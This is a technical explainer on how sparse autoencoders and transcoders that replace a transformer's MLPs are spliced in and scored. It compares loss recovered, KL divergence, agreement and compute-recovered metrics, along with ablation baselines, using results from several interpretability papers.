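# Testing whether a neural network behaves the same when an interpretable approximation replaces its MLPs

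## How a replacement is spliced in and scored

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, much of the computation happens in the feed-forward sublayers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). MLPs are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers often train a second network to imitate the MLP in a form that is easier to interpret, and study that network instead.

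Findings about the replacement apply to the original MLP only to the extent that the two behave alike. To test this, researchers splice the replacement into the network. They run the original network up to the MLP, substitute the replacement's output for the MLP's, and then run the rest of the network. The less the network's predictions change, the better the replacement has preserved what the later layers use, at least on the text tested.

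The same measuring problem comes up in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish fidelity, how closely the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalization, how well the student predicts new data. In one experiment, the student and teacher were image classifiers with the same architecture. As the student got more data to copy from, it matched the teacher better but became less accurate. It had been more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because its predictions differed from the teacher's. A spliced language model can likewise get better at predicting text while matching the original model less closely.

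### The residual stream and the MLP

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and point out that it is simply a sum: the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. Each block of the network adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP then processes each position by itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out both steps, which for a single token position come to

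$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. This distribution over possible next tokens is the model's output at that position.

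Because the MLP's output is a separate term in the sum, a researcher can replace it with another vector without changing the other terms. If the approximation produces $\hat{y}$ where the MLP would have produced $y$, the stream after the splice is $x_{\text{next}} + e$, where $e = \hat{y} - y$ is the approximation's error. Every later layer then reads a stream that is off by $e$. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and the same is true of the error.

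### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Two kinds of approximation dominate this work. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few items in a large learned dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version as

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

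The first equation encodes the vector $x$ as a long list of feature activations. ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, and after training nearly all entries are zero. The second equation multiplies each surviving activation by a fixed direction of its own, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1.$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the SAE more accurate, and penalizing the sum of the activations makes it use fewer features. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this encoder and decoder, though many newer SAEs replace ReLU with a function such as TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

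The penalty also makes the activations too small, a bias that Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. For example, if a single feature has a correct value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE minimises $(1-a)^2 + a$, where $a$ is the feature's activation. The minimum is at $a = 1/2$, even though $a = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction. When an SAE with this bias is spliced in, the later layers receive vectors that are systematically too short.

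A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs, a wide network with a single hidden layer, on the loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $z(x)$ holds the transcoder's feature activations. The change of target changes what the splice tests. With an SAE on the MLP's output, the real MLP still does its work, and the SAE then compresses the result and rebuilds it, so a good score means that the few active features carry what later layers need. A spliced transcoder bypasses the MLP altogether. Here a good score means that the transcoder can do the MLP's job, as far as the outputs go.

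Researchers can describe either kind of approximation before they splice it into anything. L0 is the average number of features active per token. A low L0 makes for explanations with few parts, and it usually costs accuracy. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the squared error of a constant guess, the mean output $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar{y}\|^2}.$$

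The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting the mean. An approximation that does worse than predicting the mean scores above 1. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

FVU weights errors equally in every direction, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A small error in a direction that many later layers read can do more harm than a large error in a direction that none of them read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore reports reconstruction (FVU) and replacement (KL divergence between the outputs) separately, and finds that the two can rank approximations differently. The adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) normally train with an extra "bridging loss" that helps their outputs fit in with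 the downstream computation. In an experiment without this loss, the normalised reconstruction error stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose, most of all when transcoder outputs replaced the final layers of the network.

A low L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE is informative. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with an unlimited number of features, exactly one of which is active at a time. In theory, it could assign a separate feature to every activation vector and reconstruct them all perfectly at an L0 of 1, yet teach us nothing. The paper treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. A fidelity score also means little without the L0 at which the approximation reached it, since allowing more active features is the easiest way to raise fidelity.

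### Running the spliced model

Researchers first run the original model on a body of text, preferably text the approximation was not trained on, and save the output distribution at every token position.

Then they run the model over the same text again. The computation is unchanged until it reaches the chosen MLP, where the researchers have attached a hook, a small function that can read or overwrite the vector passing through that point in the network. The hook passes the MLP's input to the transcoder and sends the transcoder's output into the residual stream in place of the real MLP output. (With an SAE, the hook passes the MLP's output through the SAE and sends on the reconstruction.) All the remaining layers then run with their original weights. The researchers compare the two runs' distributions at each position and average the results.

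Both runs read the same fixed text, so a wrong prediction by the spliced model at one position does not change the input at the next. However, the hook normally acts at every position, and attention in the later layers carries the resulting errors from earlier positions to later ones. The difference in output at the 500th token therefore reflects the approximation's error at that token and any errors that attention carried forward from the previous 499.

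*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the term "single-layer protocol" for a test that replaces one MLP and leaves all other layers unmodified. If a test replaces several MLPs at once, the experimenter must also choose whether each replacement takes its input from the original model's residual stream or from one that already contains errors from the replacements before it.

Studies also differ in which positions they score. Dunefsky and colleagues average the loss over a large dataset. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a much narrower test, with 50 prompts for each stage of the task and each of four model sizes. It measures the KL divergence at one position in each prompt, over only the top 100 logits. The replacement for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper uses this result to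 rule out a poor transcoder as the reason a certain kind of circuit was missing at that size. The narrow test is reasonable for that purpose because the circuits came from the same prompts, but it would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour on text in general. A KL over 100 tokens also leaves out changes in probability within the rest of the vocabulary.

### The identity run and zero ablation

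A score from a spliced run is hard to interpret by itself. A KL divergence of 0.02 could come from a slightly inaccurate approximation or from a mistake in the evaluation code. The loss may barely rise because the approximation is excellent or because the layer hardly matters. Two reference runs help distinguish these cases.

In the identity run, sometimes called the oracle, researchers splice the component's own output back in. Rajamanoharan and colleagues express this as splicing in the identity function, which works for an SAE because its input and output are supposed to be the same vector. A transcoder's input and output are different vectors, so the equivalent is to compute the real MLP output and send it through the same code that will later carry the transcoder's output. Because this should not change the model's behaviour, the KL divergence from the untouched model should be zero,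 or small enough to be explained by rounding, and the two models should agree on the top token at every position.

When they do not, the code has an error, possibly a hook at the wrong point. In most transformers the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it ($x_{\text{mid}}$), but Dunefsky and colleagues mention that the Pythia models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads $x_{\text{pre}}$ instead. Code written for the usual arrangement would pass a Pythia transcoder the wrong vector, and the resulting error would be wrongly attributed to the transcoder.

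Normalisation is another frequent source of splicing errors. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before a sublayer reads it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, but a splice has to account for it. Some models also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. When pruning neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that activation sizes in models without this later step vary so much between layers that they had to set their thresholds layer by layer. If a hook captures the MLP's output after the later normalisation but writes it back before that step, the model normalises the same vector twice.

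Reduced precision causes a milder fault. Models often run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and an approximation may run in a different format from the model around it. Converting back and forth adds small errors that can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first, so top-1 agreement may fall slightly below 100% even when the code is otherwise correct. The identity run then shows how much of any later score is numerical noise. If it gives a KL of 0.001, we can conclude very little about the approximation from a spliced KL of 0.002.

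The identity run can be done in two ways, which catch different faults. The easier way is to save the MLP's output during the first run and write it back during the second. This checks where the code writes but not where it reads, because the saved output is right whatever vector the transcoder would have received, so it would miss the Pythia mistake. The stricter way is to run the original MLP on the vector that the code is about to pass to the transcoder, then splice in the result. If that vector is wrong, the output is wrong too, and the KL rises.

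Neither way catches a hook that never fires, because if the code silently leaves the original MLP in place, the identity run and every approximation score perfectly. Zero ablation does catch it. In this reference run, the researchers replace the component's output with the zero vector, which deletes its term from the sum and leaves the rest of the stream alone. If the predictions stay exactly the same, the hook is almost certainly not working.

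The main use of zero ablation is to show how much a component matters. If removing a layer doesn't hurt the model's performance, even a bad approximation of it will look faithful. Zeroing a single MLP's output removes one term from the residual stream, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the network has computed up to that point, so equally good approximations can look very different depending on where they are spliced in. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, is less disruptive. Researchers dispute whether zero ablation is a fair baseline, since it can damage a model so badly that almost any approximation looks good by comparison.

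### Loss, divergence and agreement

Language models train to minimise cross-entropy loss. At one position this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. The units are nats. Write $CE_{\text{identity}}$, $CE_{\text{splice}}$ and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ for the average loss over the dataset in the three runs. The loss increase is

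$$CE_{\text{splice}} - CE_{\text{identity}}.$$

If splicing in the replacement raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.05 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens falls by about 5%. An increase of 0.35 nats lowers it by about 30%.

The loss recovered places this increase on the scale between the two reference runs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{splice}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{identity}}}.$$

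Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the score as 1 minus the share of the damage that remains, and Karvonen and colleagues write it with both differences reversed, but all three forms give the same value. An approximation that always returns the zero vector scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The score is negative if the approximation does worse than the zero vector, and above 100% if it lowers the loss below the original's. The losses have to be averaged before dividing, because at single positions zeroing a layer sometimes improves the prediction by luck or changes nothing, and the ratio there can be negative or infinite.

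The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on its denominator, which is how much the loss rises when the layer is zeroed. If a model has a loss of 3.00, zeroing one layer raises it to 10.00, and splicing in an SAE there raises it to 3.35, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. Zeroing a less important layer raises the loss only to 3.20, and splicing in an SAE there raises it to 3.05. This second SAE recovers only 75%, although it increases the loss by a seventh as much as the first. Readers who see only the percentage or only the loss increase are therefore likely to misjudge the other.

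Bricken and colleagues found that the features of their one-layer model recovered 79% of the loss, but they doubted that every feature in the dictionary had a clean interpretation. They also expected a long tail of features, with each further portion of the loss taking more features to explain than the last. They call it an open question how to measure the degree to which an interpretation explains a model.

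Loss depends only on the probability of the one token that came next. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the spliced model gives it $q_i$, then

$$\text{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{spliced}) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters, because the formula weights each logarithm by the original's probabilities: the penalty is heavy when the spliced model gives little probability to a token that the original considered likely. A normalised KL score follows the pattern of the loss recovered,

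$$\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{zero}} - \text{KL}_{\text{splice}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{zero}} - \text{KL}_{\text{identity}}},$$

and since the identity run should give a KL of zero, this is simply 1 minus the spliced KL divided by the zero-ablation KL.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes distributional metrics, such as KL, from decision-level metrics, such as accuracy, which depend mainly on where the boundaries between decisions lie. Top-1 agreement is a decision-level metric, and a student can do well on such metrics even when its probabilities are far from the teacher's.

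### One prediction, two splices

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how these scores differ. Suppose the original model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Splice A swaps the first two probabilities, and splice B puts nearly all the probability on the first token. The last column shows a zero-ablation run, which puts most of the probability on the third token.

| | Original | Splice A | Splice B | Zero ablation |
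|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
| KL from the original (nats) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Same top token as the original | yes | no | yes | no |
| Loss increase if token 1 is correct | 0 | +0.11 | −0.59 | +2.30 |
| Loss increase if token 2 is correct | 0 | −0.11 | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| Loss increase if token 3 is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.89 |

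For splice A the KL is $0.50 \ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.45 \ln(0.45/0.50)$, which comes to about 0.005. The original was close to undecided and so is the spliced model, yet they disagree on the top token. For splice B the sum is $0.50 \ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.45 \ln(0.45/0.05)$, or about 0.69. The original's even contest between two tokens has become near certainty, and still top-1 agreement counts this as a perfect match. (With the two distributions the other way round in the formula, splice B's KL would be 0.42, which is why a paper has to state the direction.)

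If the first token turns out to be correct, splice B has a lower loss than the original, 0.11 against 0.69. At this one position, the formula for loss recovered would give 126% for splice B and 95% for splice A. The normalised KL score ranks them in the opposite order, with 65% for B and 99.7% for A.

### When the loss increase equals the KL

Loss increase and KL are nonetheless close relatives. Whichever token $i$ comes next, the splice changes the loss at that position by $-\ln q_i + \ln p_i$, that is, by $\ln(p_i/q_i)$. Let $r_i$ be the probability that token $i$ really does come next. The expected loss increase is

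$$\sum_i r_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the next token comes from the original model itself, so that $r = p$, the expression becomes the definition of the KL divergence. For splice B, $0.50 \times (-0.59) + 0.45 \times 2.20 + 0.05 \times 0$ gives the table's value of 0.69, up to rounding.

People wrote real text, however, and the model did not, so $r$ differs from $p$. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves a gap of

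$$\sum_i (r_i - p_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

between the expected loss increase and the KL. The gap vanishes if the original's probabilities are exactly right. It also vanishes if the original's mistakes have nothing to do with the changes that the splice makes. Otherwise it can go either way. Say that in this context the first token follows 80% of the time and the second 15%. Splice B then lowers the expected loss by 0.14 nats, because it happens to push the prediction towards the truth, and splice A raises it by 0.07. Judged by loss, B looks like an improvement and A like a small failure. As a copy of the original, A is almost perfect and B is poor. If the second token follows 75% of the time and the first 20%, splice B raises the expected loss by 1.53, more than twice its KL.

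Loss changes can also cancel when averaged. An approximation that makes half of the predictions better and the other half worse may show an average loss increase near zero, but each of those changes adds to the average KL because KL is never negative. KL also gives a steadier estimate from a limited amount of text. For splice B, a single observed token gives a loss change of −0.59, +2.20 or 0, so only the average over many tokens is stable, whereas KL takes the whole distribution into account at once.

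KL is still not the right target for every purpose, since an approximation with zero KL has to reproduce the original's errors and noise, and researchers disagree about whether that is desirable. The loss on real text separately measures how much worse the model predicts once the replacement is spliced in.

### Agreement, accuracy and averages

A change of top token means more when the original model's top token led the runner-up by a wide margin. Call this margin in probability $m$. For the runner-up to overtake, the changes in the two probabilities must add up to at least $m$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the KL is at least $m^2/2$. With the margin of 0.05 in the example, this minimum is about 0.001 nats, so a tiny disturbance can be enough. With a margin of 0.80, it is 0.32 nats. A disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence of damage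 where the original was confident than at a near tie, but the percentage of matching top tokens counts both equally. That percentage also depends on the text, since predictable passages have wide margins and raise the agreement for any approximation.

Stanton and colleagues also warn that agreement is hard to interpret when the networks being compared differ in accuracy. Suppose three independently trained classifiers get 55%, 75% and 95% of their answers right. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because they are both right at least that often, even though neither copied the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the original student does, the agreement comes from both networks being good at the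 task and is not evidence of copying.

Task accuracy measures fidelity even less directly. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used transcoders to replace all 12 MLPs in the image half of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The spliced network agreed with the original's top label 90.2% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. If both figures come from the same images, the splice changed about one answer in ten but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so either most changes were from one wrong label to another, or the gains and losses of correct labels nearly balanced. The changed answers may not matter to someone who wants to use the spliced network as a classifier, but they matter much more than the drop in accuracy to someone who wants to explain why the original gave a particular answer to a particular image.

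All of these scores are averages, and an average KL can hide a few very bad positions. For example, the average over 1,000 positions is 0.01 if every position has a KL of 0.01, but also if 999 have a KL of 0.001 and the last has a KL of 9. At that last position, the original model may have been almost certain of a token to which the spliced model gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Top-1 agreement for the second set could still be 99.9%, and the 99th percentile of the KL would be only 0.001. The failure would show up only in the maximum KL or in an inspection of the worst positions one by one. Even if the approximation fails completely on only one token in a thousand, that token might be a digit, a name or a "not" that the sentence's meaning depends on.

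## GPT-4's autoencoder: 98.2% of the loss recovered, 10% of the training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI inserted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

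The SAE rebuilt the whole residual stream, rather than replacing a single MLP, at a point five sixths of the way through the network, so everything the earlier layers passed on had to go through it. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the TopK rule to fix the number of active features. Only 7% of its features were "dead" (no longer activating on anything), so a mostly unused dictionary doesn't explain the lost performance. GPT-4's size may partly explain it, since larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. The team used contexts of only 64 tokens throughout and warns that this may be too short to elicit GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

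### How both scores can be true

Zeroing the residual stream at that depth leaves the last sixth of GPT-4 with nothing to base a prediction on, so the loss becomes very high. Even an SAE that reconstructs the stream only roughly has a far lower loss, so it scores close to 100%. Gao and colleagues make the same objection to the metric and give the 98.2% only in a footnote.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" prefers to measure the pretraining compute recovered, which is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced model, divided by the compute used to train the original.

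To estimate it, researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, ideally with the same design and data as the original, and measure their losses on the same text. They fit a curve to the results, find where it reaches the spliced model's loss, and read off the compute at that point. A common form for such a scaling curve is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + (CE_{\text{identity}} - L_\infty)\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-b},$$

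where $C_0$ is the original's training compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and $b$ determines how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. Setting $L(C)$ equal to the spliced model's loss and solving for the compute gives

$$\text{compute recovered} = \left(\frac{CE_{\text{identity}} - L_\infty}{CE_{\text{splice}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Researchers who don't have a series of models can use the original model's training curve to find how far into training it first reached the spliced model's loss. This tends to make the share of compute recovered look bigger, because a large model partway through training usually has a higher loss than a smaller model fully trained with the same compute. The large model therefore needs more compute to reach a given loss.

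An example with invented numbers shows how GPT-4's autoencoder can recover 98.2% of the loss but only 10% of the training compute. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.00, the floor is 1.60 and $b$ is 0.15. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of $1.60 + 0.40 \times 10^{0.15}$, or 2.165. If zeroing the stream raises the loss to 11.00, a splice with a loss of 2.165 recovers 8.835 of the 9.00 nats of damage, which is 98.2%. On this curve, small differences near the top of the loss-recovered scale correspond to large differences in compute. An SAE that recovered 99.0% of the loss would recover 26% of the compute, and one that recovered 99.9% would recover 86%.

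The table adds two more illustrative cases, with compute figures from the same curve.

| Illustrative case | Original loss | Spliced loss | Zeroed loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two scores as GPT-4's SAE | 2.00 | 2.165 | 11.00 | 98.2% | 10% |
| Poor splice, destructive zeroing | 2.00 | 3.00 | 13.00 | 91% | 0.02% |
| Good splice, mild zeroing | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.10 | 80% | 91% |

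The poor splice gets the higher percentage of loss recovered, although it lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens by 63%, and a model trained with about one four-thousandth of the compute would do as well. The good splice lowers that mean by only 2%. (The original in that row is a weaker model, and the 91% is a share of its own training compute.)

Loss increases are also hard to compare across models. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the same increase is more serious in a better model. On this curve, adding 0.165 nats to a loss of 2.00 gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute, but adding it to a loss of 3.00 gives the loss of a model trained with about half.

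Compute recovered corrects for this, but the 10% doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features. It also doesn't mean that the spliced model behaves like a smaller GPT-4, because two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes.

### Comparing layers and sites

The same reversals occur in real models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues publish the original, spliced and zeroed losses for SAEs at many points in Gemma-7B, a Google language model. Its original loss on their test text is 2.54. The table shows four of their gated SAEs, which determine whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it activates.

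| Site in Gemma-7B | L0 | Loss increase from zeroing | Loss increase from the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 28.5 | 17.05 | 0.242 | 98.6% |
| Attention, layer 13 | 28.1 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 63.8% |
| MLP, layer 27 | 20.3 | 23.57 | 1.381 | 94.1% |
| MLP, layer 13 | 36.0 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76.4% |

The SAE on the layer 27 MLP raises the loss about 130 times as much as the one on the layer 13 MLP. It also uses fewer features, but that explains only part of the larger increase, since another SAE on the layer 27 MLP has 59 active features and still raises the loss by 0.22. The layer 27 SAE nevertheless scores much better on loss recovered, because zeroing the layer 27 MLP raises the loss over 500 times as much as zeroing the layer 13 MLP.

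Some of the zeroed models do worse than random guessing. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a loss of $\ln 256{,}000$, or 12.45 nats. With the layer 27 MLP zeroed, the loss is 26.11 nats, so the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. If 0% were set at the loss from random guessing instead of the zeroed model's loss, the layer's SAE would score 86% rather than 94%.

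Compute recovered doesn't make sites comparable either. If Gemma-7B followed the illustrative curve above, the SAE on the layer 13 attention output would recover 96% of the compute, but deleting that output would still leave 91%.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found a similar pattern in a release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, even though the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three sites. They suggest this is probably because one sublayer contributes only a small part of the stream. An SAE that gets 20% of an MLP's output wrong leaves most of the stream intact, whereas the same error in the stream itself distorts the whole input to the later layers.

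Comparing SAEs is much simpler when they are for the same site in the same model and researchers test them on the same text. The original and zeroed losses are then constants, so loss increase, loss recovered and compute recovered all rank the SAEs in the same order. To compare SAEs at different sites, a reader needs to know both how much the splice raises the loss and how much removing the component raises it.

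### The dispute over zero ablation

When the Gated SAE researchers presented their results online, a critic asked why they used zero ablation as the baseline. Zeroing seemed to destroy the model's predictions completely, so recovering 90% of the loss might not mean much. The critic guessed that GPT-2, a far weaker model, would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, and suggested measuring the equivalent loss of compute instead.

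The researchers largely agreed that zero ablation isn't a great baseline, and one of them preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. They had used zero ablation mostly to stay consistent with Anthropic's earlier work. It is also slightly easier to explain, since a mean baseline requires researchers to specify which data they averaged over. The choice didn't affect the paper's main conclusion, because the paper compares gated with ordinary SAEs at the same sites. They added the raw losses to the updated paper so that readers could rescale the scores.

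They had more reservations about compute equivalents. Calculating one requires smaller models and a precise scaling curve, as well as the SAE and the model it was trained on. The curve must be precise because small changes to it can greatly change the result. If the floor in the illustrative example were 1.70 instead of 1.60, with the same exponent, the splice would recover 5% of the compute instead of 10%. The critic replied that small models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them.

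One of the researchers also objected that compute figures don't carry over well from one site to another. The critic answered that this is true of any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. The researcher then withdrew the objection, saying that compute figures can be rescaled against an ablation, as losses can.

### Mean and resample ablation

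In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that zero ablation may be too harsh. They say mean ablation or resample ablation may be more principled. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its real output on other, randomly chosen text.

The argument for mean ablation is that an approximation shouldn't get credit for learning a constant. One of the ordinary SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B's layer 6 MLP has an L0 of 0.2, so on most tokens no feature is active and the SAE outputs the same fixed vector. It still recovers 42% of the loss against zero ablation. A mean baseline would probably remove most of that credit, since the mean is also a fixed vector. It would also make the behavioural score consistent with the fraction of variance unexplained, which already uses the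 mean as its baseline.

Mean ablation can also fail as a baseline. An ordinary SAE on Gemma-7B's layer 27 attention output has almost no active features, yet it recovers 121% of the loss because the spliced model's loss (2.43) is lower than the original's (2.54). When Rajamanoharan and colleagues investigated the anomalous scores at this site, they found that mean ablation could lower the loss there too. The denominator, which is the increase in loss from ablation, would then be negative and the percentage would be meaningless. They also found that the SAEs' training text wasn't identical to Gemma's pretraining data, so the original model may have been slightly miscalibrated for that text. Switching to compute wouldn't help much, because a splice that lowers the loss recovers more than 100% of the compute.

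A mean vector can also be unlike anything the component outputs. For example, if a component outputs two opposite vectors equally often, their mean is zero, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting a vector that the component produced on another text. But that vector carries information about that other text, which may cause errors in the later layers. The result also depends on which texts the researchers draw, so they need to average over many of them.

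Using mean ablation as the baseline doesn't remove the difference between sites. Lieberum and colleagues point out that mean ablation of the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean ablation of a single layer. A percentage measured against that baseline would therefore still make SAEs on the residual stream look better than they are.

### Raw losses and current practice

Kissane and colleagues kept zero ablation for consistency with earlier work, but recommend that researchers also record the raw losses with and without the SAE. In their main results for GPT-2 Small, the SAE for the attention output at layer 0 recovers 99% of the loss with 3 active features, and the one at layer 8 recovers 76% with 20. We can't tell from these percentages alone which SAE harms the model's predictions more.

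Lieberum and colleagues drop the percentage and use the loss increase as their primary metric, with the fraction of variance unexplained as a secondary one. They average over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and exclude special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text. The loss increase still depends on the kind of text. Of the kinds they tested, the SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The Gemma Scope training data was probably mostly English, which may explain the poor result on Europarl. Loss increases from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used similar text.

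SAEBench, the 2025 benchmark from Karvonen and colleagues, still scores reconstruction by loss recovered relative to zero ablation, though its software also calculates KL divergence. It uses 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so its losses aren't directly comparable with Gemma Scope's, even for the same SAEs. The choice of baseline matters little for the benchmark's main comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the residual stream at one layer of each of two models. Within each model, the percentages therefore rank the SAEs in the same order as the increases in loss would.

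The more serious problem they found is that this ranking doesn't reliably predict how useful an SAE is for other purposes. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, recovered less of the loss than several rival designs at low L0. Yet they did best on most of the benchmark's tests of whether features match known concepts and keep different concepts separate. A better baseline would not have revealed this, because every SAE in the comparison shared one.

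In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski, along with the studies of transcoder adapters and CLIP, compared the models' outputs directly, using KL divergence or top-1 agreement. Compute recovered is still used too, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports it for a small four-layer language model.

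## One MLP replaced by a transcoder, then by written explanations

Transcoders became a serious alternative to SAEs in 2024, when Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion. Others had suggested transcoders but hadn't explored them in detail. Dunefsky's team varied the weight of the sparsity penalty in the training loss given earlier to produce transcoders that ranged from very sparse to fairly dense, and did the same for SAEs on the MLP's output.

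They spliced each of these into its model, ran 3.2 million tokens of web text and plotted the loss against L0. In all three models the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs at a given L0, even though transcoders have the harder task, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, the team lacked the compute to tune everything separately, so they chose a learning rate that suited transcoders and used it for the SAEs too, which favoured the transcoders.

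Transcoder and SAE features were about equally easy to interpret. The researchers looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

They also tried a narrow task. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 37, and the MLP at layer 10 plays a large part in this. When the team replaced that MLP with a transcoder and zeroed all but a handful of its features, the remaining features recovered most of the model's preference for later years. Matching this would have taken many more of the MLP's own neurons. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the preference, and adding one feature that raised the scores of all the possible years about equally made the result sharply worse.

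### Adding a skip connection

On Pythia-160M, a smaller model, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that plain transcoders raised the loss slightly more than SAEs did. They proposed adding a linear path from input to output, which they call a skip connection:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

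The first term is an ordinary transcoder. The second multiplies the MLP's input by a matrix that is the same for every token. When training starts, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the MLP's mean output, so an untrained skip transcoder has the same effect as mean ablation.

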